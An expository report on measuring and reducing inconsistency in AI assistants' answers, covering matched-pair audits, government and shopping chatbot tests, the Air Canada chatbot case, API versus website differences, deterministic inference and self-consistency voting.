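In a matched pair, two sessions are identical except for one cue. To test the effect of complaints, the auditor could put "My last parcel came a week late and I'm furious" before the jacket question in one session, and "My last parcel came on Tuesday and I've unpacked it" in the other. The second message controls for the presence and length of an earlier message. A third session should contain a relevant fact, such as a purchase date after the shop dropped the sale exception. If the verdict doesn't change there, the assistant is ignoring context, and its stability in the other two sessions doesn't show that it can tell relevant context from irrelevant context.

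The auditor should run each session many times and compare the shares of each verdict. Raw agreement is a poor measure because it can hide large differences between sessions. If two sessions give "refund" with probabilities p and q, the disagreement rate between them is only (p − q)² higher than the average rate within them. Suppose neutral sessions wrongly give "refund" 10% of the time and angry ones 30%. Answers disagree 34% of the time between the two kinds of session and 30% of the time, on average, within them. The difference is only four percentage points, although angry customers get three times as many false promises.

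An auditor who runs each session about 60 times would detect a difference between 10% and 30% four times out of five. Detecting a shift from 50% to 48.8% by counting verdicts would take roughly 25,000 runs of each session, so it helps to read the model's probabilities directly, as Kearney and colleagues did.

Even carefully matched prompts may still differ in more than the cue being tested. An angry version may also make a demand, and a dialect version may be less familiar or less clear. Testing several pairs per cue, and having speakers of the dialect check the dialect pairs, makes it less likely that one odd sentence explains the result.

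### Another language

The evidence on language here comes from political and moral questions, which have no answer set by a rule. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten comparisons between pairs of models reversed when the language changed from English. The broad pattern held with a second translation, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording. They also cite a study of five Western European languages that found very few significant differences. A model's political leaning in French is weak evidence of whether it will apply a returns rule correctly in French.

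A moral-judgement experiment is more directly useful because it shows that coding a reply by its opening "yes" or "no" can be misleading. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. The opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, but appeared to conflict in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" This is because languages differ in how they answer negative questions. In Japanese, for example, answering "yes" to "Can't I get my money back?" can mean "That's right, you can't."

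A program that codes this "yes" as "refund" would report a contradiction between the shop's English and Japanese answers even if both mean that the customer gets no refund. The auditor should code the meaning of the whole sentence and have a speaker of each language check a sample.

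## Tests of deployed assistants, across services, channels and dates

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the model, the prompt and often the settings. People who test a working service usually choose only the question, but they get the answer the public would get, produced with the service's hidden instructions, search and filters in place. Most ask each question once, so they can measure how often the service is wrong but not how often it gives contradictory answers to the same question.

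An assistant's accuracy on single answers still limits how often it can contradict itself by giving one person a right answer and another a wrong answer to the same question. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. If it always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, such contradictions never occur. If every question has the same 10% chance of a wrong answer, they occur 18% of the time, which is the maximum. Narrowing that range requires asking the same questions more than once.

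### Government assistants

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using British government guidance. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the four-week pilot inside the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670.

Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% at the latest. Answers often failed the strict standard because they covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% were not all incorrect. The assistant answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to answered questions, about 79% of the questions within its scope got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

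The Government Digital Service did not report asking any question twice. Its only finding about inconsistency is that some people in the web pilot got no answer because of how they phrased a question. The developers then had the assistant ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. People who phrased the same question more clearly presumably got an answer, but the Service gives no count of such cases.

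The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides, tried common tax questions on the app in May 2026 and reported three examples in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). In one, the assistant correctly said that £5,000 of bank interest is below the £10,000 level at which savings income requires a tax return, and added that other factors might still require one. In another, it wrongly said that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

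The third example shows how hard such answers can be to code. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment. The assistant opened with "No" and only later suggested checking the income threshold. A coder or customer who stopped reading after the opening would take the answer as "no". The right verdict is "depends", because people have to repay if their total taxable income is above £35,000, and the question didn't mention other income.

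LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, but its sample was much smaller. The choice of documents limits the assistant's answers. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the assistant draws on general guidance and not on the manuals of HMRC, the British tax authority.

A writer for the consumer organisation Which? accidentally came closer to a repeat test when she asked the assistant several times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It declined every time, even when she rephrased the question, but on the third attempt it gave a different reason, saying that its answer might have broken the service's content guidelines. The repeated refusals are evidence of consistency, though the changing messages might make the assistant seem inconsistent to a user.

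The same writer asked about tax on rent, and the assistant's answer left out Making Tax Digital, a new reporting scheme that applies to landlords with income above £50,000. When she asked about the scheme by name, the assistant gave its thresholds and dates, but a landlord who has never heard of the scheme wouldn't know to ask. This is an omission rather than a contradiction, and a test that scored only the second question would have missed it.

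The Government of Canada ran three trials of a similar service, AI Answers, between June 2025 and January 2026. People asked 7,851 questions in all. Evaluators put accuracy at 94%, 95% and 96.7% in the three trials. In the last one, English answers were 96.9% accurate and French answers 96.1%.

Those two figures come from different people's questions, so they don't show that the same question gets the same verdict in both languages. For other languages, the system translates the question into English, answers it, and translates the answer back. This should keep verdicts similar across those languages, because only the translation can differ, apart from ordinary variation between runs. The third trial also found more errors in answers to follow-up questions than in answers to opening ones, which fits the experiments on conversations. The government reports the increase as 2% but doesn't say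 whether it means percentage points.

### Variation across questions is not inconsistency

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested models rather than deployed services, but used the kind of questions that such services receive. The team, led from the Open Data Institute in London, had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, with the questions in the style of real ones on forums such as Reddit. They then asked each of 11 models up to 7,355 of the questions at temperature zero.

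Another model split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. Precision is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, capped at 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so unsupported claims lower it even when the reply contains the whole answer. For example, if a reference answer has five facts and a reply makes ten claims, five of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is 0.67.

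Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score without examples in the prompt, 0.87. It also made about 17 more claims per reply than the reference answers did. An average of 0.87 requires precision of at least 77%, so the judge must have counted most of those claims as supported by the reference text, which was typically 500 characters long. Either the replies repeated the same facts many times, or the judge, a small Llama model, accepted claims that the text didn't support.

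Majithia and colleagues conclude that high variance makes the models less trustworthy, but they measured variance across questions. The standard deviations, from 0.18 to 0.36, show that a model does well on some questions and badly on others. An assistant with that profile could still repeat every answer word for word when asked again. Each model answered each question once in each of two prompt formats, so the benchmark measures error but does not measure how much answers vary between reruns.

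The errors can be serious. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed this could spend money on a needless court case. Models declined to answer at most 1.6% of the time, so they almost never warned users by refusing in such cases.

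### Tests that repeated the questions

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* reports a test by the American personal finance company NerdWallet. Three colleagues each asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity the same seven questions, producing 63 transcripts.

Three of the questions came from a practice quiz that the US tax authority publishes for tax professionals, and each had a single right answer. The chatbots got nearly all of them right, regardless of who asked. This is encouraging for fixed policy questions, but the quiz is public, so the models may have seen it in training. The sample is also small, since three testers putting three questions to three chatbots produced only 27 answers. Even a perfect score on 27 independent answers would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

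Answers to the other four questions, which asked for advice or estimates, varied much more. For the same fictional taxpayer, one chatbot estimated a bill of about $32,267 and another estimated "tens of thousands". The same chatbot recommended FreeTaxUSA as the best tax software to one tester and TurboTax to another.

Some of these differences came from the sessions, so they don't measure only the random variation between runs. The testers answered the chatbots' follow-up questions from a prepared life story, so the conversations diverged. They also told the chatbots to forget earlier chats, but details from previous questions still turned up in the answers, and one chatbot apparently used the location of a tester's internet connection to decide where taxes were due.

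Product.ai ran a larger test. The company checks product claims, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots get them wrong. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai asked 220 shopping questions five times each on the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 8,794 replies. It found a repeatable conflict over some checkable fact for 86% of the questions.

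Cawley (2026), in *Study*, an article for the technology site Tech.co, misread this as the assistants being wrong 86% of the time. If one assistant gives a price of $900 and seven give $1,000, the question has a conflict, but seven of the eight may be right. Of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listed price. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300.

The 86% also depends on how many answers are compared. Eight versions and five repeats give 40 answers per question. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of containing a detail that clashed with the rest, 87% of questions would have at least one clash (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Product.ai counted only conflicts that it called repeatable, which presumably excludes many one-off slips, so the calculation shows that comparing more answers raises the percentage, but not by how much.

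A more useful figure for a single shop is how often one assistant contradicts itself. Of the eight tested, Gemini's free version did so most often, on 29% of occasions, according to The News International. Paid versions were more accurate in some cases. Claude's rate of costly errors fell from 44% on the free version to 21% on the paid one, but Gemini's barely changed, from 56% to 54%.

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 shopping questions written by real users three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results. They measured the overlap between two lists of recommended products as the number of products that appeared on both lists divided by the number of distinct products across the two.

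The average overlap between repeats was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If two lists have five products each, sharing one product gives an overlap of 0.11 and sharing two gives 0.25, so a ChatGPT user who asked again would typically see one or two of the same products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" were counted as different products. Whether the reply recommended any product at all varied far less, changing among the three repeats for only 11% to 13% of questions.

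"Best phone" has no single right answer, so these results can't be used to predict how much answers about the sale jacket will vary. They do fit the NerdWallet pattern, in which answers vary most when the question is most open-ended.

### The airline chatbot and the airline's web page

The best-known dispute over conflicting answers is about a refund from Air Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page on the website, where the airline ruled out claims after travel.

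Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about later claims. Moffatt bought two full-price flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused, though an employee later conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that the correct rule was on its website anyway. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's replies. It found that the airline had not explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website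 against another. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

In this case two channels disagreed, but nothing suggests that the chatbot's answers varied at random. It may have given every bereaved customer the same wrong answer. The case also isn't evidence about language models, because Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. But a shop would be in much the same position if its chat promised refunds on sale goods while its returns page offered only exchanges.

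Users can bear the cost of a chatbot's wrong answer. Which? explains that British taxpayers who act on an error by GOV.UK Chat still owe the tax and may owe a penalty. HMRC is bound by its own wrong advice only in narrow circumstances. One condition is that it was reasonable for the taxpayer to rely on the advice, and the app repeatedly displays warnings to check the linked guidance.

### Why channels disagree

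A company's channels can differ at every stage between the customer's question and the reply. The table uses the sale jacket example to show the usual causes of different answers.

| What differs | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Model | The app runs an older model that overlooks the sale exception |
| Instructions | Only the website chat has an instruction to check whether an item was on sale |
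| Documents | The website chat searches the current returns page, while the app searches last year's copy |
| Length limit | The phone line reads out "Yes, within 30 days" and cuts off "unless you bought it in the sale" |
| Speech recognition | The phone line transcribes "sale jacket" as "suede jacket" |
| Update schedule | The shop drops the sale exception on 1 June, but the phone line applies it for another week |

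Length matters because a voice assistant that read out only the first sentence of the winter fuel answer would have turned an incomplete answer into a wrong one. The auditor should also save the phone line's transcripts to check for speech recognition errors. If a transcript is wrong, typing it into the website chat will probably reproduce the wrong verdict, and the fault is in the speech recognition rather than in how the assistant answers.

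The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes a study by BeSeenByAI, which sells services that make websites easier for AI systems to read. The company found 136 websites where an automated reader could see no price, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each brand cost. About 78.5% of the replies gave a price anyway.

The assistants gave different numbers for 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible. The researchers read all 38 of these conflicts. In ten, an assistant had the wrong number for the right company, and in six it had priced a different business with the same name. Another 17 compared different plans or billing periods, four were effectively the same price, and one was the researchers' own data error. Only 16 of the 38 were plain mistakes, so the rate of real contradictions was closer to 16%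 than to 39%. The 17 mismatched plans are largely a fault of the question, because a careful assistant would have answered "depends" instead of giving a number.

On a control group of 50 sites with visible prices, the assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often as on sites that hide them. Companies that hide their prices may also have more complicated ones, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. The study asked each question only once, so some of the disagreement between assistants may be random variation between runs. Still, a shop can easily follow the practical advice to publish its returns rule as plain text on one page and have every channel read that page.

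### Programming interfaces and consumer apps

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used a programming interface (API), but customers use apps and websites. *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)*, an audit of chat interfaces, argues that API tests therefore miss what people encounter.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times through the API and five times through the consumer website. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory, and submitted matching questions within seconds of each other. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to use it.

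Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites, and repeatability was also lower. The table shows the share of pairs of runs that were both right or both wrong, for four of the systems and on average across all seven.

| System | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
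| Average of all seven | 96.9% | 94.8% |

On average, 5.2% of pairs disagreed on the websites and 3.1% through the API, a gap of 2.1 points that makes disagreement about two-thirds more common on the websites. The gap was uneven. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, it reached 18.4 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model picks the word that completes a sentence. That system's overall gap of 5.6 points is a plain average over nine benchmarks, so WinoGrande alone accounts for about two of those points.

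Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API by adding, for five systems, versions of the companies' hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' level, so hidden instructions may well explain much of the websites' lower repeatability. They did not explain the accuracy gap between the websites and the API, which averaged 6.5 points in either direction without the instructions and 6.4 with them. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers couldn't confirm that a website and its API ran the same version of a model, so different versions may account for part of the gap.

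When assistants search the web, the sources they cite also differ between the website and the API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each of their shopping questions to the ChatGPT website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's API. On average, the two replies had only 12% of their cited websites in common. Some of that difference is run-to-run variation, since two repeats shared only 26% of their sources on the ChatGPT website and 38% through the API. The access route therefore makes a difference beyond this variation, though a smaller one than the 12% suggests. Gemini showed the same pattern, with 15% shared between the routes and 30% and 43% within them.

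An auditor without access to a company's chatbot might build a copy from the same model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that such a copy is unlikely to be faithful unless the auditor knows the underlying model and the chatbot's instructions. If the real chatbot also has external filters, the copy can't show how it handles the content those filters are meant to catch. The shop's own auditor knows the model, instructions and filters, and can use cheap API runs to look for causes of disagreement. But the disagreement rate the shop reports should come from tests of the website chat, the app and the phone line.

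### One model from several hosts

Even a model sold under one name can differ between suppliers. Many companies download open-weight models and rent out access to them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a host may store the model's weights with fewer digits to save money, add a hidden watermark to the text, or train the model further, possibly without telling customers.

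Their test collects replies from the host and from the original model, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same source. It uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a score for how similar two texts are,

discrepancy² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If two sets of replies, A and B, come from the same source, texts in A resemble texts in B as much as texts within each set resemble one another, and the test result is close to zero. With about ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering four Llama models as giving a different mix of replies from the original weights published by Meta.

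Hosts can differ in their mix of texts without differing in their verdicts. A watermark, for instance, may change the wording without changing any refund decision. The shop can run the same test on verdicts by setting the similarity to 1 when two codes match and 0 otherwise. The test then compares disagreement between hosts with disagreement within them, as in the example of neutral and angry customers.

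The Llama results are two years old, and hosts may have become more careful or less since then. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) again measures how services that offer nominally the same open-weight model differ when tested from the outside. A shop whose software automatically switches to the cheapest host may have added a source of variation that it can't see in any of its own settings.

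### Changes over time

Services also change from month to month, and some changes are warranted because the rule itself has changed. On the day of Canada's 2025 budget, the AI Answers team added special instructions within an hour of the announcement, and its evaluators found all the answers to public questions about the budget clear and accurate. By contrast, chatbots tested by NerdWallet gave a standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000, offered an expired tax credit for electric cars, and denied an existing deduction for overtime pay. They seem to have used old rules in the first two cases and missed a new one in the third.

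The operators' accuracy figures are weak evidence that the assistants improved. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, a large increase, but its developers changed the underlying models and the rest of the system during that period, and did not report using the same test questions throughout. In Canada, each trial drew questions from different web pages. The size of the first Canadian evaluation is also unclear, because the Government of Canada gives it both as 800 questions and as 13% of the total, which would be about 230. If it was 800, chance would not easily produce the rise from 94% to 96.7%, but if it was 230, the rise has a standard error of about 1.7 points and chance could explain it.

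Reusing the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the shop's assistant is right 90% of the time. The variance of a single score is then 0.09, and suppose 0.04 of it is between questions and 0.05 between runs. The auditor asks 50 questions five times each, every month. With a new random set of questions each month, the standard error of the change between two months is √(2 × (0.04 + 0.05/5)/50), or 4.5 percentage points. With the same 50 questions, the differences between questions cancel out, provided the same questions are hard for the assistant in both months. The standard error falls to √(2 × 0.05/250), or 2 points.

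The answer key also needs a date. Majithia and colleagues expect their benchmark to go out of date almost as soon as they release it, because GOV.UK changes constantly. An auditor who doesn't update the key will record an assistant's correct switch to a new rule as a fall in accuracy.

### How would a helpline do?

Whether 90% accuracy is good depends on the alternative. British government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to LITRG, and one purpose of GOV.UK Chat is to reduce that number. Its developers reported that it scored better than consumer chatbots on questions about government, but neither they nor the Canadian trials included a comparison with helpline staff. So these evaluations can't show whether people are more likely to get the right answer by asking an assistant or by phoning.

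Scripted test calls would fill the gap. Callers given the same facts would phone at different times and ask different advisers the same questions. Coders would then assess the advisers' and the chatbot's answers together, without knowing which source each came from. If the helpline is right 80% of the time and the chatbot 90%, the study would need roughly 200 independent answers from each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking several advisers each question would also show how often the helpline's advisers disagree with each other.

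The insurance audit gives reason to expect some disagreement among helpline staff, but it can't show how much, because underwriters use judgement while a helpline adviser can look up the rule. Advisers can also ask for missing facts, such as the caller's other income, so test callers need a prepared answer to every likely question. Omissions need to be coded too. In Moffatt's phone call, the employee, on the available evidence, gave correct information about the fare but left out the rule the customer needed.

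### What outside testers can't see

A field test has the great advantage of including everything between the customer and the model. It can show that a service gave two people conflicting answers, or that its chat contradicts its web page, but it is much worse at showing why. For example, the ChatGPT website doesn't tell logged-out visitors which model they are using, and companies may send some users to a trial version without announcing it.

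Testing through a website is also slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in any three hours, to avoid overloading the services and triggering their defences against bots. At that rate, the 4,500-answer design from the section on variance components would take 90 hours, and the company might update its assistant during that time. If the auditor tested the website on Monday and the app on Thursday, an update on Wednesday would look like a difference between channels.

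Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reshuffled their questions before each of three passes, so that a change in the service would not fall on the same questions every time. Unlike an outsider, the shop can also record the model version, the instructions and the retrieved documents with every reply. When two customers get different verdicts on the sale jacket, its auditor can compare the two records and see which of these changed.

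## Reducing variation in the model: decoding, voting and training

A shop can try to make its assistant more consistent by changing how the model picks its words, by taking a vote over several answers, or by training the model further. All three methods can make answers more stable without making more of them right. If a share p of answers to a yes/no question is right, 2p(1 − p) of pairs of customers get conflicting answers, whether chance or wording causes the conflicts. Across the three wordings of the jacket question, 75% of answers are right, so 37.5% of pairs conflict. A method can lower that rate only by moving p further from 50%, and it helps customers only if p goes up.

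### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Setting the temperature to zero, where a supplier offers the option, adds no expense and removes the deliberate randomness in picking words. But it doesn't always return the model's most common verdict. Suppose the correct answer to a policy question is "no refund", and a model opens its reply with "Unfortunately" 40% of the time, "Yes" 35% of the time and "Of course" 25% of the time. At temperature zero it always refuses the refund, which is correct, although 60% of sampled answers promise one. If "Yes" opened 40% of replies and two different refusals opened 35% and 25%, temperature zero would always give the wrong answer, although only 40% of sampled answers were wrong.

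A fixed seed makes random sampling repeatable. SGLang, a program for running open-weight models, accepts a seed with each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. But if a wording gets a wrong verdict in 10% of draws, a fixed seed has a 10% chance of giving that wrong verdict to everyone who uses the wording. Over many wordings, accuracy and the share of conflicting pairs stay about the same, because the seed only turns variation between runs into variation between wordings.

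### Deterministic inference

Server load can still change the output after the shop has fixed the temperature and the seed, because it changes the batch size, which affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines removed this cause with batch-invariant kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip and add up the numbers for a request in the same order at every batch size. For example, when a model uses 1,000 earlier tokens to compute the next one, ordinary software may split them into four pieces of 250, or another number of pieces, to keep the chip busy. The batch-invariant version always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

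The chip then can't use the fastest method for each batch. In the company's test, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, now have deterministic modes of this kind. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes a single setting that turns the mode on if the server has a suitable Nvidia chip. LMSYS reports that SGLang's version takes 34% longer on average and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

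*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown by taking advantage of how rarely rounding changes a token. The system generates text in the usual fast way, then recomputes a stretch of it in a batch of fixed size. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one and continues from there. The user sees only checked tokens, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check. In a test where only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary operation. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests and produced 415 tokens per second.

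CoRun, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CORUN*, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates replies in batches padded to 256 entries with dummy requests. On three large models, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when few people are using the service. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded size exceeded 64. It would therefore suit an overnight audit of thousands of questions better than a website chat with few users.

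The two groups report conflicting results on LLM-42's speed when every request needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, while the CoRun team found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Gond's group tested only Llama-3.1-8B, where LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens. In the CoRun team's tests, it rejected 18% of tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. Anyone considering LLM-42 would therefore need to test it on the model they plan to use.

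Deterministic modes don't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two deterministic configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. They compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch size, how the software split up the prompt, and its reuse of stored calculations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched every time in three of the four configurations. With Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. Most mismatches of this kind are too small to change a word of the output, but some will change one.

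Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, comes with machine-checked proofs of determinism, which rest on some unproved assumptions about the compiler and chip. The researchers also point out that determinism doesn't guarantee correct output, since an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones. Its proofs cover a single chip and a fixed configuration. For models spread over several chips, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* offers kernels whose results don't depend on the number of chips.

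The shop benefits mainly when it investigates complaints, because it can reproduce the reply a customer received if it has recorded the full input and kept the same setup. It can also test a change to the instructions without rounding noise affecting the comparison. The effect on customers is probably small, because two customers rarely send identical text in identical sessions. A shop that rents a model through a programming interface can't install any of these systems.

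### Voting within one wording

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency voting, in which a model writes out its reasoning several times per question, with random sampling, and the most common final answer is used. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K maths problems from 56.5%, for a single answer without random sampling, to 74.4%.

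Voting works well in maths because right answers match each other, while wrong ones tend to be spread over many different numbers. Policy questions have only a few possible verdicts, so wrong answers match each other too. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, the probability that the right answer beats a given wrong one approaches 1 if the right answer is more likely in a single run, and 0 if it is less likely. If a model gives three verdicts with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first is almost certain to win if there are enough votes, even though most single answers disagree with it.

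The website chat gets the jacket question right 95%, 95% and 35% of the time on three equally common wordings. Suppose it now answers each customer's message several times and returns the majority verdict.

| Votes per customer | Right, good wordings | Right, bad wording | Overall accuracy | Variance between wordings | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35% | 75.0% | 0.080 | 0.1875 |
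| 3 | 99.3% | 28.2% | 75.6% | 0.112 | 0.185 |
| 9 | 100% | 17.2% | 72.4% | 0.152 | 0.200 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Three votes help slightly, because the two good wordings gain more than the bad one loses. With more votes, the good wordings can barely improve, while the bad one keeps getting worse. In the limit, run noise disappears, so an auditor who only reran identical questions would report perfect consistency, even though total variance rises from 0.1875 to 0.222 and the share of conflicting pairs from 37.5% to 44.4%.

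Voting has turned random variation into a stable difference between users. Before, a customer who used the third wording could ask again and had a 35% chance of getting the right verdict each time. Now this customer always gets the wrong verdict, while someone who phrases the question differently always gets the right one. If the third wording is more common among people writing in a second language, the shop has made its service consistently worse for them. Temperature zero would have much the same effect with only one call per question, provided the model's most likely reply to each wording contains the verdict it gives most often for that wording.

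### How often voting backfires

In real tests, the share of questions on which voting lowers accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B make the same yes/no judgements nine times. A single call was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and accuracy on those criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero follows from the method, because the paper used the same nine calls to sort the criteria into groups and to vote, so the size of the group is the more useful result.

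Voting lowers the chance of a right answer more often on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. In tests of very small models on maths, *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that voting replaced a correct temperature-zero answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. In one case, voting was three percentage points less accurate than a single answer.

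Strong models make fewer errors, so voting has less to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that using 15 answers instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a maths test from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. This removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, which could justify the cost if each error does serious harm, though Loo considers it poor value. On another test, a smaller Gemini model gained only 0.4 points from using 20 answers, or one question out of 250. Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the results may partly reflect that model's choices.

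Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but the errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. On a ten-option test, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same question matched 75% of the time with reasoning and 60% without. Across all the tests, the share of questions that the Qwen3 models got right in fewer than half of eight runs fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning. The two effects on voting roughly cancelled out, and in maths voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

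Simple signals of confidence are a poor guide to which questions to vote on. In Bahuguna's tests, when a model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, model and test, and none was reliably better than plain voting. The shop can do better because it can check the right verdict on its test questions against a written rule. It can then find the wordings that usually fail and fix them before it turns on voting.

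Voting across different models doesn't remove errors the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, since the 15 included weaker models and someone choosing a model may not know beforehand which is best.

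### Voting across wordings

The assistant can also reword the customer's message in several ways, answer each version and return the majority verdict. If it answers each of the three jacket wordings once, the majority is right 93.6% of the time, compared with 75.6% for three votes on the customer's own wording. Both methods need about the same number of answers. Voting across wordings also lowers the share of conflicting pairs to 12%, because the verdict no longer depends on which of the three wordings the customer used.

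This works because most of the wordings lead to the right verdict. If two of the three usually failed, voting would tend to give the wrong verdict even to customers who had phrased the question well. Rewriting adds another risk, because a version that leaves out the sale changes the right verdict to "depends". In practice, the rewrites would also vary with the original message, so two customers would not get exactly the same set.

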